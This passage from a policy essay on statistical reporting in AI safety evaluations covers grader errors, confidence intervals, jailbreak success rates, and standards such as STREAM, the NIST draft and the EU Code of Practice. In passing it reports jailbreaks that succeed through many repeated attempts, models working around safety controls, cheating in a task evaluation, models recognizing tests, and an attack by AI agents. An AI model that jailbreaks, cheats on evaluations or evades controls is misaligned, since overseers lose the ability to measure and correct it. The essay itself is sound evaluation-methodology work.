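The detection rate is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. In their example, the grader is right 80% of the time for both systems but makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The rates below are calculated from the other figures they give.

| | System A | System B |
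|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 76% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

With 1,000 attacks on each system, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 10 to 18 points. Readers would have strong statistical evidence for a difference that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem in practice. Two automated graders often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

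Even a fixed answer key can be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Because of these errors, a model that was confident and correct could lose points for overconfidence. When the Princeton researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every model scored better at predicting its own success.

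### Tests that miss the danger they name

A test can also measure the wrong thing accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. One was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?" They found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of ten requests in the political category and clearly would not for two. The other seven were borderline. A high compliance rate on such requests shows very little about safety.

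Two attack success rates may not measure the same thing. In one study, a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. The researchers tried the new method 392 times on each request and counted a success if the best try worked, but they judged the established method on a single answer. If one try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success.

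Even with only 100 requests, the 95% intervals for the two results would have been 81% to 94% and 23% to 41%, far enough apart to look conclusive. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old drug by how many survive three. They also tested repetition without any clever attack, sending Llama 2 each unmodified request 50 times with its randomness setting turned up. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

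The gap between tests and real use is harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A confidence interval around those scores would have described benchmark performance accurately without revealing the increase in errors.

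### Results that stay unpublished

Developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs five equally good, independent tests of the same ability and publishes only the lowest score. The chance that the published 95% interval lies entirely below the model's true score rises from 2.5% to about 12%. Readers can't tell that the other four scores were left out.

Evidence of deliberate selection is scarce, partly because outsiders see only what developers release. Vishwarupe and colleagues object that developers typically publish scores, summaries or selected examples, without enough material for anyone to repeat the test. Outside testers face limits too. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential information, but OpenAI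 had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information.

### Why medicine still requires intervals

Medical studies also have systematic errors. Patients drop out, doctors guess who received the drug, and companies leave disappointing trials unpublished. So besides confidence intervals, the CONSORT guidelines require authors to explain how they concealed the assignment of patients to groups, who knew which treatment each patient received, and what biases may remain.

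The objection that intervals suggest false precision is a weak reason to leave them out. Removing the "± 5" from "59% ± 5" doesn't remove any bias, and it makes the result look more precise. An interval that covers only sampling error is best read as a lower limit on the total uncertainty. Even if the interval lies entirely below a danger threshold, the developer still has to show that systematic errors are too small to push the true value above it.

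Random assignment protects a medical trial against many sources of error, including ones nobody thought of, and most AI tests lack this protection. Sampling error therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of the total uncertainty in a benchmark score than in the result of a good drug trial.

### Measuring some of the bias

Developers can measure some systematic errors by changing the test conditions on purpose. The Princeton researchers reword instructions, reorder data and simulate software failures, and they run each task five times. If scores vary between equally reasonable wordings with a standard deviation σ, and the developer averages over J of them, the standard error becomes approximately

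√(SE² + σ²/J)

where SE is the standard error from sampling the questions. If SE is 2 points and σ is 5, the usual interval extends about 4 points either side of the score. Including the uncertainty from using a single wording widens this to about 11 points, and averaging over ten wordings brings it back down to 5. Wording can matter far more than this. Apollo Research cited a 2023 study in which changes in prompt formatting moved the scores of some open models by up to 76 points.

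Averaging over wordings is less suitable for tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will look for the wording that works best. For these tests, the developer could report the best result and how extensively it searched for better wordings. It could also publish scores at several token limits, so that readers can see whether the scores were still rising at the highest limit.

Grader errors are easier to correct. If experts check a sample of the grader's decisions, the developer can estimate the true rate as

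(measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For System B it gives (60% − 30%) / (90% − 30%), or 50%, which is correct. With 1,000 attacks, the ordinary interval around the measured 60% runs from 57% to 63%. If the developer estimated the grader's error rates from 100 expert-marked answers, half of them harmful, the interval for the corrected rate would be much wider, from about 36% to 64%. If a rule required the first interval but not the expert check, readers would see only the narrower interval, which excludes the correct rate.

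### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Some systematic errors matter less when developers compare models, because the errors affect every model equally. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, examined METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for the models' time horizons by only 14%. But if the times were all too high or too low by about as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

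Comparing models doesn't cancel a bias that grows with their ability. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models gained more from extra tokens, so the fitted trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Similarly, in the comparison of o1 and o3, the easier format may have hidden only the stronger model's improvement.

A stable trend can also be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons to reveal such problems.

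The errors hardest to express as a number arise when a model recognizes that it is being tested or a developer chooses a poor test. Rewording a scenario doesn't help if the model recognizes every version as a test, and a developer can't measure how far a test misses a danger that has never occurred. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", a change it had discussed in an August 2026 risk report. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents involving models' behavior in cyber evaluations. A larger sample of its existing tests might not have revealed that risk.

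The objection is also stronger against requiring a level of precision than against requiring disclosure. If a developer had to reach a margin of error of three points, the cheapest way would be to use thousands of multiple-choice questions, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models can often find the right answers to such questions by shortcuts.

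## What do current AI laws and standards ask for?

Under several voluntary standards, people who test AI models should now report how uncertain their results are. The EU's Code of Practice carries more legal weight, but it mentions sample sizes only as one way to show that a test is sound, and the detailed results go to a regulator, not the public. Most of this guidance is recent. *Audit Cards* (April 2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI tests, found that most regulations and frameworks lacked guidance on rigorous reporting.

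### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM standard in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, but no single test has to meet all of them, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting all of them. The standard is voluntary for developers, and outsiders can use it to grade their reports, as Reed and colleagues did.

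To meet the minimum on one criterion, a developer has to state how many different items the model answered. If it used only part of a longer test, it earns full credit by also giving the full test's length and explaining how it chose the subset. The minimum on a second criterion is a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs. A developer that compares a model with people has to state how many people took part, and for full credit must also report an uncertainty measure for their scores.

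STREAM requires all of this to appear in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for a figure that appears only in the benchmark's original paper, so Anthropic would have had to state how many virology questions were behind Mythos 5.1's score. Developers may leave out hazardous details if they show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party.

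STREAM is less helpful on what an interval should describe. It gives an example answer for each criterion, written about an invented AI model. The example for uncertainty reads "mean = 47.3% (95% CI = 42.1% - 52.5%)", based on ten runs, but doesn't specify whether the interval is for benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

Another example lists a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same average. If that is the spread between the ten runs, the standard error is 8.2/√10, or 2.6 points, and the 95% interval extends 5.1 points either side. The interval in the model answer extends 5.2 points, so it probably describes benchmark accuracy. The examples aren't fully consistent, though, because a table elsewhere gives the same interval for five runs, where the same spread would produce about 7 points either side.

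The difference could change a safety conclusion. In another example, a test has 48 questions, and if graders marked each one right or wrong, the interval for generalized accuracy could be as wide as 34% to 61%. McCaslin and colleagues use 60% as an example of a threshold below which a developer could rule out a capability. Only the narrower interval lies entirely below 60%, yet a developer could earn full credit on the uncertainty criterion with either.

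### The NIST draft

In January 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, released NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, for public comment until March 31. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guidance as voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, use or test AI systems. In July, an international group of AI institutes that includes the US still cited the initial draft in its own guidance.

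The last of the draft's three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. According to a comment by Princeton University researchers, this includes statistical analysis, sharing the details of a test and qualifying any claims evaluators make. The draft names both the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items as sources of variation, so it points to generalized accuracy more clearly than STREAM does. It also warns that a statistical analysis may miss variation due to the format of the prompt.

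The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing the result for each item as well as the overall score. This could be more useful to readers than an interval, because anyone with those results and a list of which items belong together could calculate the correct interval for grouped items or make a paired comparison of two models. Few model reports include enough data to do either.

The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to make repeated runs a basic requirement. It instead lists the number of trials per item as a setting to choose by weighing cost against uncertainty. Suppose two models each solve 70% of the tasks in a test, but one always fails on the same 30% while the other fails on different tasks each time. Users can learn which tasks to avoid with the first model, but they can't rely on the second for any task. A single run would give both models the same score and confidence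 interval.

### Ten AI institutes agree on a minimum

The AI institutes of nine countries and the EU study how to test advanced AI through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the network published *Best Practice*, which AISI describes as the network's first guidance document. It is mainly for outside evaluators, but developers could apply it to their own tests.

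The guidance covers all three numbers at issue. Under it, evaluators should use a power analysis "where possible" to decide how many items they need, run each item several times and record the number of runs, and report results with a suitable measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error, confidence interval or credible interval. The advice on uncertainty is a single sentence in a list of common problems to look for while debugging a test, and it doesn't specify which kind of accuracy to estimate or how to handle grouped items.

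The guidance also leaves out much of the evidence in safety reports. It covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. The network excluded:

- red-teaming and tests of safeguards
- tests in which a model acts as an agent, using tools or working through long tasks
- assessments that require an expert's judgment
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it is able to do
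- human uplift studies

It also left out how to interpret results. Of the Mythos 5.1 results discussed earlier, the advice clearly covers the virology benchmark but not the crop-disease exercise or the rate at which the model worked around safety controls. Some of the advice would still apply to those two, and the network refers readers to other guidance for agent tests and uplift studies.

In the same document, the network also recommends splitting a benchmark, typically using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and the other 20% to 30% for the reported result. This shrinks the sample used for the reported result, but evaluators who use the same items for both may fit their prompts to those items and overestimate the model's ability.

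A quarter of the 322 questions in the published virology test would leave about 80 for the final score, and the margin of error around a score of 58% would grow from about 5 points to about 11. The 33-question bioweapons benchmark would have only seven to ten questions left for the final score. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark could set aside a smaller share for adjustment. With a small benchmark, evaluators have to accept more sampling error in return for less systematic error, and readers can judge the added sampling error only if evaluators state how many questions remained in the final test.

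### Canada's advice on what to publish

Network members also wrote a series of posts to accompany the guidance. Canada's federal industry department, ISED, contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the most direct of the official documents. It proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals", and it applies to developers and government agencies as well as outside evaluators.

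ISED also defines the interval as the range of scores to expect on a different set of similar questions. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89% by the Wilson method. ISED considers this range more meaningful than the score on the original 100. A developer that followed this advice would report generalized accuracy, meaning the accuracy expected across similar questions.

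ISED's advice on comparing models is weaker. In its example, two models score 83 and 87 out of 100, and ISED treats their overlapping confidence intervals as a sign that there may be no statistical reason to prefer either. This is fair with 100 questions. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the intervals would still overlap slightly, but the difference between the models would be statistically significant, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 7 percentage points. A developer that relied on overlap could wrongly report that a more dangerous model was no different from its predecessor.

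ISED recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Evaluators should withhold dangerous test content, methods of getting around safeguards, and enough of the questions to keep them out of training data. These reasons for withholding information would not normally apply to the number of questions or the width of a confidence interval. ISED also warns that very rigid standards could encourage developers to game them.

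### Rules for outside evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organizations, has a standard called AEF-1, which deals largely with whether evaluators have enough access to a model and are free to report what they find. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it follows it by disclosing its funding, the model versions it tested, the tools and settings it used, and the results. Developers see the report before publication and may point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavorable findings.

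SecureBio also commits to giving readers enough detail to interpret the results properly. Its list of such details does not include sample sizes or confidence intervals, but SecureBio presents the list as key examples from AEF-1, not the full standard. A reader could reasonably argue that interpreting a result like "refused every request" requires knowing the number of requests.

The NIST draft suggests publishing item-level results, but SecureBio reports only overall statistics so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train their models to do better on them. This is a good reason to withhold item-level results, but outsiders then can't make paired comparisons. The evaluator can make these comparisons itself and publish the difference with its confidence interval, which reveals nothing about individual tasks.

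### A conference checklist

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has a more enforceable requirement. Authors must complete a checklist, and organizers can reject a paper that lacks one. McCaslin and colleagues describe the 2019 version of the checklist as perhaps the most successful reporting standard in machine learning.

In recent years, the checklist has included a question about error bars or other information on statistical significance. Under its instructions, authors should explain which source of variation the bars represent and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, much as authors in the *BMJ* may report that patients had no part in a study.

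Many researchers at AI companies already know these rules because they often publish at NeurIPS. But developers don't submit their model reports to conferences, and conference organizers can't delay a model's release.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is one way they can show compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. The Commission's powers include requesting information, getting access to a model and recalling it from the market.

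Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories test their models with "high scientific and technical rigour" as part of the full risk assessment before release. They must ensure that the tests are reproducible and have internal validity, meaning that the results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting and free of methodological flaws. The tests must also have external validity, which means the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

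The glossary's definition of internal validity lists ways to demonstrate it, beginning with "large enough sample sizes" and "measuring statistical significance and statistical power". The list also includes repeating a test under different conditions, keeping test data out of training and reporting how far human graders agree. Confidence intervals are not on the list.

These are examples rather than requirements, because the list begins with "may be shown by, e.g." and not with "including", which the Code defines as introducing the minimum that a term requires. According to the glossary, the right evidence will also vary with the risk and the type of test. A signatory could therefore try to demonstrate internal validity without a power calculation. This flexibility makes sense for a three-day exercise with weapons experts, where a power calculation may be meaningless, but it is harder to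 justify for a multiple-choice benchmark.

The Code's section on reporting to the EU's AI Office provides a stronger basis for requiring the numbers. Before releasing a model, a signatory prepares a Model Report, which is separate from the public model reports discussed so far, though a developer could choose to publish it. It describes the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them". The Code lists some of this information, such as how the developer ran and scored the tests, but the word "including" makes the list a minimum. The AI Office could reasonably argue that nobody can understand a score of 79% without knowing the number of questions. A signatory could reply that the Code's drafters would have listed sample sizes if they had wanted them in every report.

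The AI Office receives much more than the public does.

| | What the AI Office receives | What the public summary has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to understanding the risks | A high-level description of the risk assessment's results |
| Methods | How the developer ran and scored the tests and brought out the model's abilities | Nothing specific |
| Examples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request | Nothing specific |
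| Permitted removals | Only what national security laws require | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

Signatories have to publish this summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Smaller companies may also give the AI Office less detail. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 was more than 200 pages long and went well beyond a high-level description, but a developer could publish far less and still follow the Code.

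The five random examples let the AI Office check a test for obvious faults, but they are too few to measure how often errors occur. If an automated grader marked 10% of the answers wrongly, there would be a 59% chance that five random examples included none of its mistakes. With 50 examples, that chance would be about 0.5%. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to supply "a sufficiently large number" of examples if the AI Office asks.

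The AI Office may also see the test results late. The full report is normally due by the model's release, but a developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the developer sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. This report doesn't have to include the section with the detailed test results, so the AI Office could have the developer's conclusion without those results until the full report arrives.

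For that conclusion, signatories estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, but they may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate" rather than a number. They must also include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty. The Code's examples of uncertainty in risk assessments are weak elicitation, which is a systematic error, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code sets no confidence level or minimum sample size.

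Signatories run lighter tests at intervals while they develop and operate a model. These tests are exempt from the standard of rigor, so they don't have to meet the requirements on internal validity. If a light test raises concerns, the developer may have to investigate further or carry out a full assessment. But a short test with few items can easily miss a growing capability, and then the result wouldn't prompt further investigation.

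### How voluntary advice could become an obligation

Voluntary guidance may influence how the AI Office applies the Code. Signatories commit to tests that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The EU belongs to the network that published the July guidance, so it has endorsed reporting uncertainty as best practice for automated tests. A signatory that gave the AI Office percentages from such tests without stating their uncertainty would struggle to describe its work as state of the art.

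The Code defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as the best methods at a given time. If most of them kept publishing results without confidence intervals, a signatory could argue that intervals were not yet best practice. A similar argument about the "state of the art" would be weaker, because that term depends on the forefront of research and not on what companies usually do.

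California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, whereas the most detailed information under the EU Code is not made public. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why.

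SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A correctly calculated percentage is not false just because it is reported without a sample size or confidence interval. But if a developer announced that testing had ruled out a catastrophic capability, and the test had only ten questions, the attorney general might have a case that the announcement was misleading.

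The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Repeating a test requires knowing which items it used and how many times the model attempted them, so the records would have had to include the sample size even if the law never used the term. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

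## What would a workable mandate say, and what would it cost?

A mandate could impose any of four duties on a developer, listed here from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. State the number of items, runs, participants and graders behind each result.
2. Add an interval, with its confidence level and the source of variation it covers.
3. Explain why the sample is large enough to support the safety claim.
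4. Reach a fixed minimum sample size or precision.

The first two take very little work for most tests, because the developer already has the data. The third takes some planning. Only the fourth requires a developer to run larger tests.

### Four duties, three kinds of test

One rule would have to cover tests as different as the 322-question virology benchmark, a three-day red-teaming exercise like the one for Opus 4, and PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. One pass through PaperBench costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

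| Duty | Virology benchmark | PaperBench | Expert red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the counts | Easy | Easy, but there are several to choose from | Experts and hours, but no obvious items |
| Add an interval | Easy | Possible, but wide | Usually meaningless |
| Justify the sample | A short calculation | An admission of what the test can't detect | Reasons in words |
| Reach a minimum | Possible by adding easy questions | Very expensive | Possible by splitting up conversations |

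A mandate to report sample sizes has to specify what developers should count. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, and a grading model checks its work against 8,316 criteria. A developer could truthfully report a sample of 8,316, but the number of papers matters most for a claim about research ability in general.

Each paper gets its own score. If those scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval would extend about nine points either side of the average, which is wide but informative. In red-teaming, experts follow up whatever looks promising, so their attempts are not a random sample, and developers can't use the rule of three to estimate a failure rate from three days without a success. A mandate to report intervals would have to let developers write "none" and give the reason.

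The duty to justify the sample adapts better. With a 50% threshold on the virology benchmark, the developer would state that it can rule out the capability only if the model answers at most 143 of the 322 questions correctly (44%). For PaperBench, it would say that 20 papers are too few to detect an improvement of a few points. For the red-teaming, it would explain why these experts, with these tools and this much time, would probably have found a serious danger, and say whether they were still making progress when they stopped.

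A fixed minimum suits none of the three well. The developer would need about 170 papers to bring the margin on PaperBench down to three points. At the same cost per paper, each pass would cost about $81,000, excluding the cost of writing the new grading criteria.

No single minimum sample size works even for one kind of test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared AI coding agents and calculated that detecting one model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, while telling apart agents that use the same model would take roughly 39 to 113. A minimum of 30 runs would waste money on the first comparison and be too low for the second.

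A regulator could instead require a level of precision. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes that testers choose a minimum number of runs, a target interval width and a budget, then keep running the model until they reach the target or exhaust the budget. To get an interval one point wide on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, one model needed 30 runs and another 67. Those intervals describe only the 164 problems, though. For new problems of the same kind, the first model's margin of error could be almost 4 points instead of 0.4. The rule would therefore have to specify that the required precision applies to accuracy on new problems.

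### The price of more runs

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that authors would need several hours to write a full inventory of a paper's safety claims, with the scope and uncertainty of each. A model report has more claims than a conference paper, so its developer might need a few days. Calculating an interval takes minutes if the developer has kept the score on each item and knows which items belong together.

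The large costs come from extra runs. The table below lists Hugging Face's April 2026 estimates for a single run, and the last column multiplies them by eight.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost of one run | Cost of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4 to $1,600 | Up to $12,800 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 | Up to $22,600 |
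| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | About $44,000 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | About $9,500 | About $76,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 | About $320,000 |

Costs depend heavily on the model and the software around it. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of more than $2,200 for one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, another set of software tasks, with the most expensive of three frontier models. The PaperBench and MLE-Bench figures come from tests of older OpenAI models, so testing a current model might cost more or less.

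These sums are small for a frontier developer. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million. Even the $320,000, which pays for testing nine models at an average of about $36,000 each, would be less than 1% of that.

Outside evaluators would find compliance much harder to afford than developers would. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. *Audit Cards* warns that fuller reporting alone is a burden for small organizations, which often have little time or money. A fixed minimum for everyone could therefore leave only a model's developer able to publish a compliant test of it.

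Testers can save money on simple benchmarks by using fewer questions. Hugging Face cites a method that cut a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. Similar methods for agent tests cut costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. They are also designed mainly to rank models correctly, whereas a developer that wants to rule out a danger needs to know how a model compares with a threshold, or how often it fails. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), which offers a way to get narrow intervals on a fixed budget, warns against treating its efficiency estimates as safety guarantees or as evidence that unobserved failures didn't occur.

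### Would it delay releases?

Stating sample sizes and confidence intervals would not noticeably delay a release, and a developer can justify its sample size before the model is ready. More runs take more computing time, but much of the work can be done in parallel. For *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), researchers ran 35 model tests, with 30 samples of each question type and eight complete passes. This took more than 3,500 hours of computing, but they finished in under two weeks by using several machines at once.

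Trials with human participants are harder to run in parallel. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and a developer that replaces its models every couple of months can't run a trial like that for each one. A mandate could let developers rely on a trial of an earlier model if they explain why the result still applies.

Outside testers have the least time. The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Limits on how fast testers may query a model can also prevent them from collecting enough data. If a rule required precise results from these testers without giving them more time, the main effect would be that they attempted fewer tests.

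When testing time is short, developers can help testers by showing them the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. Charnock and colleagues point out that this gives a more precise estimate than seeing only the answers. But a tester could also use such access to work out details of the model's design.

### Hazardous detail and commercial secrets

Developers have good reasons to withhold hazardous questions and lists of successful jailbreaks, but those reasons rarely apply to a sample size such as "400 questions" or a confidence interval such as "32% to 44%".

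One exception is the number of outputs a company monitors, which may reveal how much its staff or customers use a model. The company could instead publish a lower limit, such as "at least 30,000 outputs", and readers could still apply the rule of three.

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed three levels of secrecy for biological tests.

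| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, main findings, participants' expertise, how the developer analyzed the results, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted experts, governments and other developers | Detailed methods, full threat models, detailed interpretation of results |
| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

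The Forum lists a study's statistical power among the limitations that belong in public reports. Developers can hardly discuss power without revealing sample size, so their own industry group has in effect accepted that most sample sizes are safe to publish. But the Forum's proposal would limit CONSORT-style reporting of uplift studies, because it would share their detailed methods only with trusted experts or keep them private.

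Under the Forum's proposal, the right tier can also depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish only the overall level of risk. Withholding hazardous details makes sense, but if developers withheld statistics too, readers would see full figures mainly for the reassuring tests. Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, which readers can't judge without a sample size.

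In their May 2026 proposal, Vishwarupe and colleagues attach a penalty to secrecy. It applies to papers at NeurIPS, and authors would assign each safety claim to one of three tiers:

- **Public.** Authors release enough for others to rerun the test, and can make the claim at full strength.
- **Controlled.** A confidential panel or an approved auditor examines the material, and the public sees a summary. Authors can make a strong but qualified claim.
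- **Restricted.** Nobody outside can check the material. Authors may mention the result as background, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

Their checklist also covers whether authors report an interval or another measure of uncertainty for every numerical safety claim. Reviewers should flag figures without one and recommend a revision.

Letting developers keep test details secret but limiting what they can claim is better than exempting them from the mandate. A developer that refused all outside checks could write that it had run a test it would not describe and had found nothing alarming, but not that "testing ruled out this capability".

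The proposal's sample submission shows how a developer could avoid the duty to report an interval by stating its main conclusion in words. The submission, an invented paper, claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts, but gives neither the model's score nor an interval. It does give an interval for a less important claim about refusals. The panel accepts the threshold claim, although the automated grader disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample and the paper did not allow for this when comparing the result with the threshold. A mandate should therefore require the figures behind any claim about a threshold, whether or not the claim contains a number.

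### Ritual compliance

A reporting rule can produce paperwork that nobody uses, as when medical authors printed confidence intervals and then ignored them. AI researchers already have a version of this problem. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) tested 10 models on 1,295 scientific queries but answered "No" to the standard conference question about error bars, citing the prohibitive cost of repeated runs. The whole evaluation cost about $350, so running it five times would have cost about $1,750.

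They could also have calculated one kind of interval without more runs. For a model that got half of the larger set of 800 queries right, the 95% interval would be about ±3.5 percentage points if the queries were independent. The researchers acknowledged that they had no error bars, but a checklist that accepts "too expensive" without a cost figure is easy to satisfy.

A mandate could require developers to state in one sentence how the confidence interval compares with the threshold, such as "the whole interval lies below the threshold" or "the interval includes the threshold". This would make it harder to report an interval and then ignore it. A developer that says it couldn't afford more runs should also have to state their estimated cost.

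### Frozen methods and convenient tests

Opponents could fairly object that the science is too young for detailed rules. Miller's formulas would have been an obvious choice for a mandate in 2024, but a year later Bowyer and colleagues showed that the usual interval was too narrow for small tests. A law could avoid locking in such mistakes by requiring developers to state which formula they used instead of prescribing one, so that readers could judge the method and developers could change it. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a yearly review of the thresholds that determine which models their rule covers, and a regulator could also review a reporting template every year.

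The other worry is that developers would favor tests that give narrow intervals, such as long multiple-choice tests, over agent tasks or red-teaming that may be better measures of real danger. A bad test can still give precise results. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark.

This temptation is strongest under a fixed minimum, because a good but small test would break the rule. It is weaker under the other three duties, provided that "no interval, because the experts chose their own lines of attack" counts as a complete answer. Even then, a developer may prefer the test that looks more scientific.

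### Fixing the threshold before the test

None of the four duties would stop a developer from choosing its threshold after seeing the score. If a model scored 58% with an interval of 53% to 63%, the developer could decide that danger begins at 65% and still report every number correctly.

Medical researchers limit this kind of freedom by registering their outcomes in advance. An AI developer could file a short, dated plan with a regulator or an outside assessor before testing a model. The plan would list the tests, the threshold for each, the scoring rules, the sample size and how the developer would reach a verdict if the results conflicted. The developer would publish the plan with the results, leaving out hazardous details, and explain any changes. It could still report unplanned tests if it labeled them as such.

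The plan should include scoring rules because they can affect the result more than the sample does, as they did in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR applied its usual rule to attempts that involved cheating and also published the results under other rules. A developer that hadn't set a rule in advance could report whichever figure it liked.

A vague threshold would defeat the purpose. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If two informed groups can disagree about whether the same models have crossed a threshold, the plan needs to specify both the threshold and how to measure whether a model has crossed it.

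Timing is difficult too, because developers test a model throughout its training. They could use early results as a pilot to estimate how much scores vary, then register the plan before testing the version they intend to use. Registration shouldn't wait until public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught problems like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which arose much earlier in development. For models used internally, the plan would have to be ready before staff started using them.

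### Who could enforce it

Developers publish their own model reports, so no editor can reject them the way a medical editor can reject a paper. Regulators, conferences and outside assessors could each do part of an editor's job.

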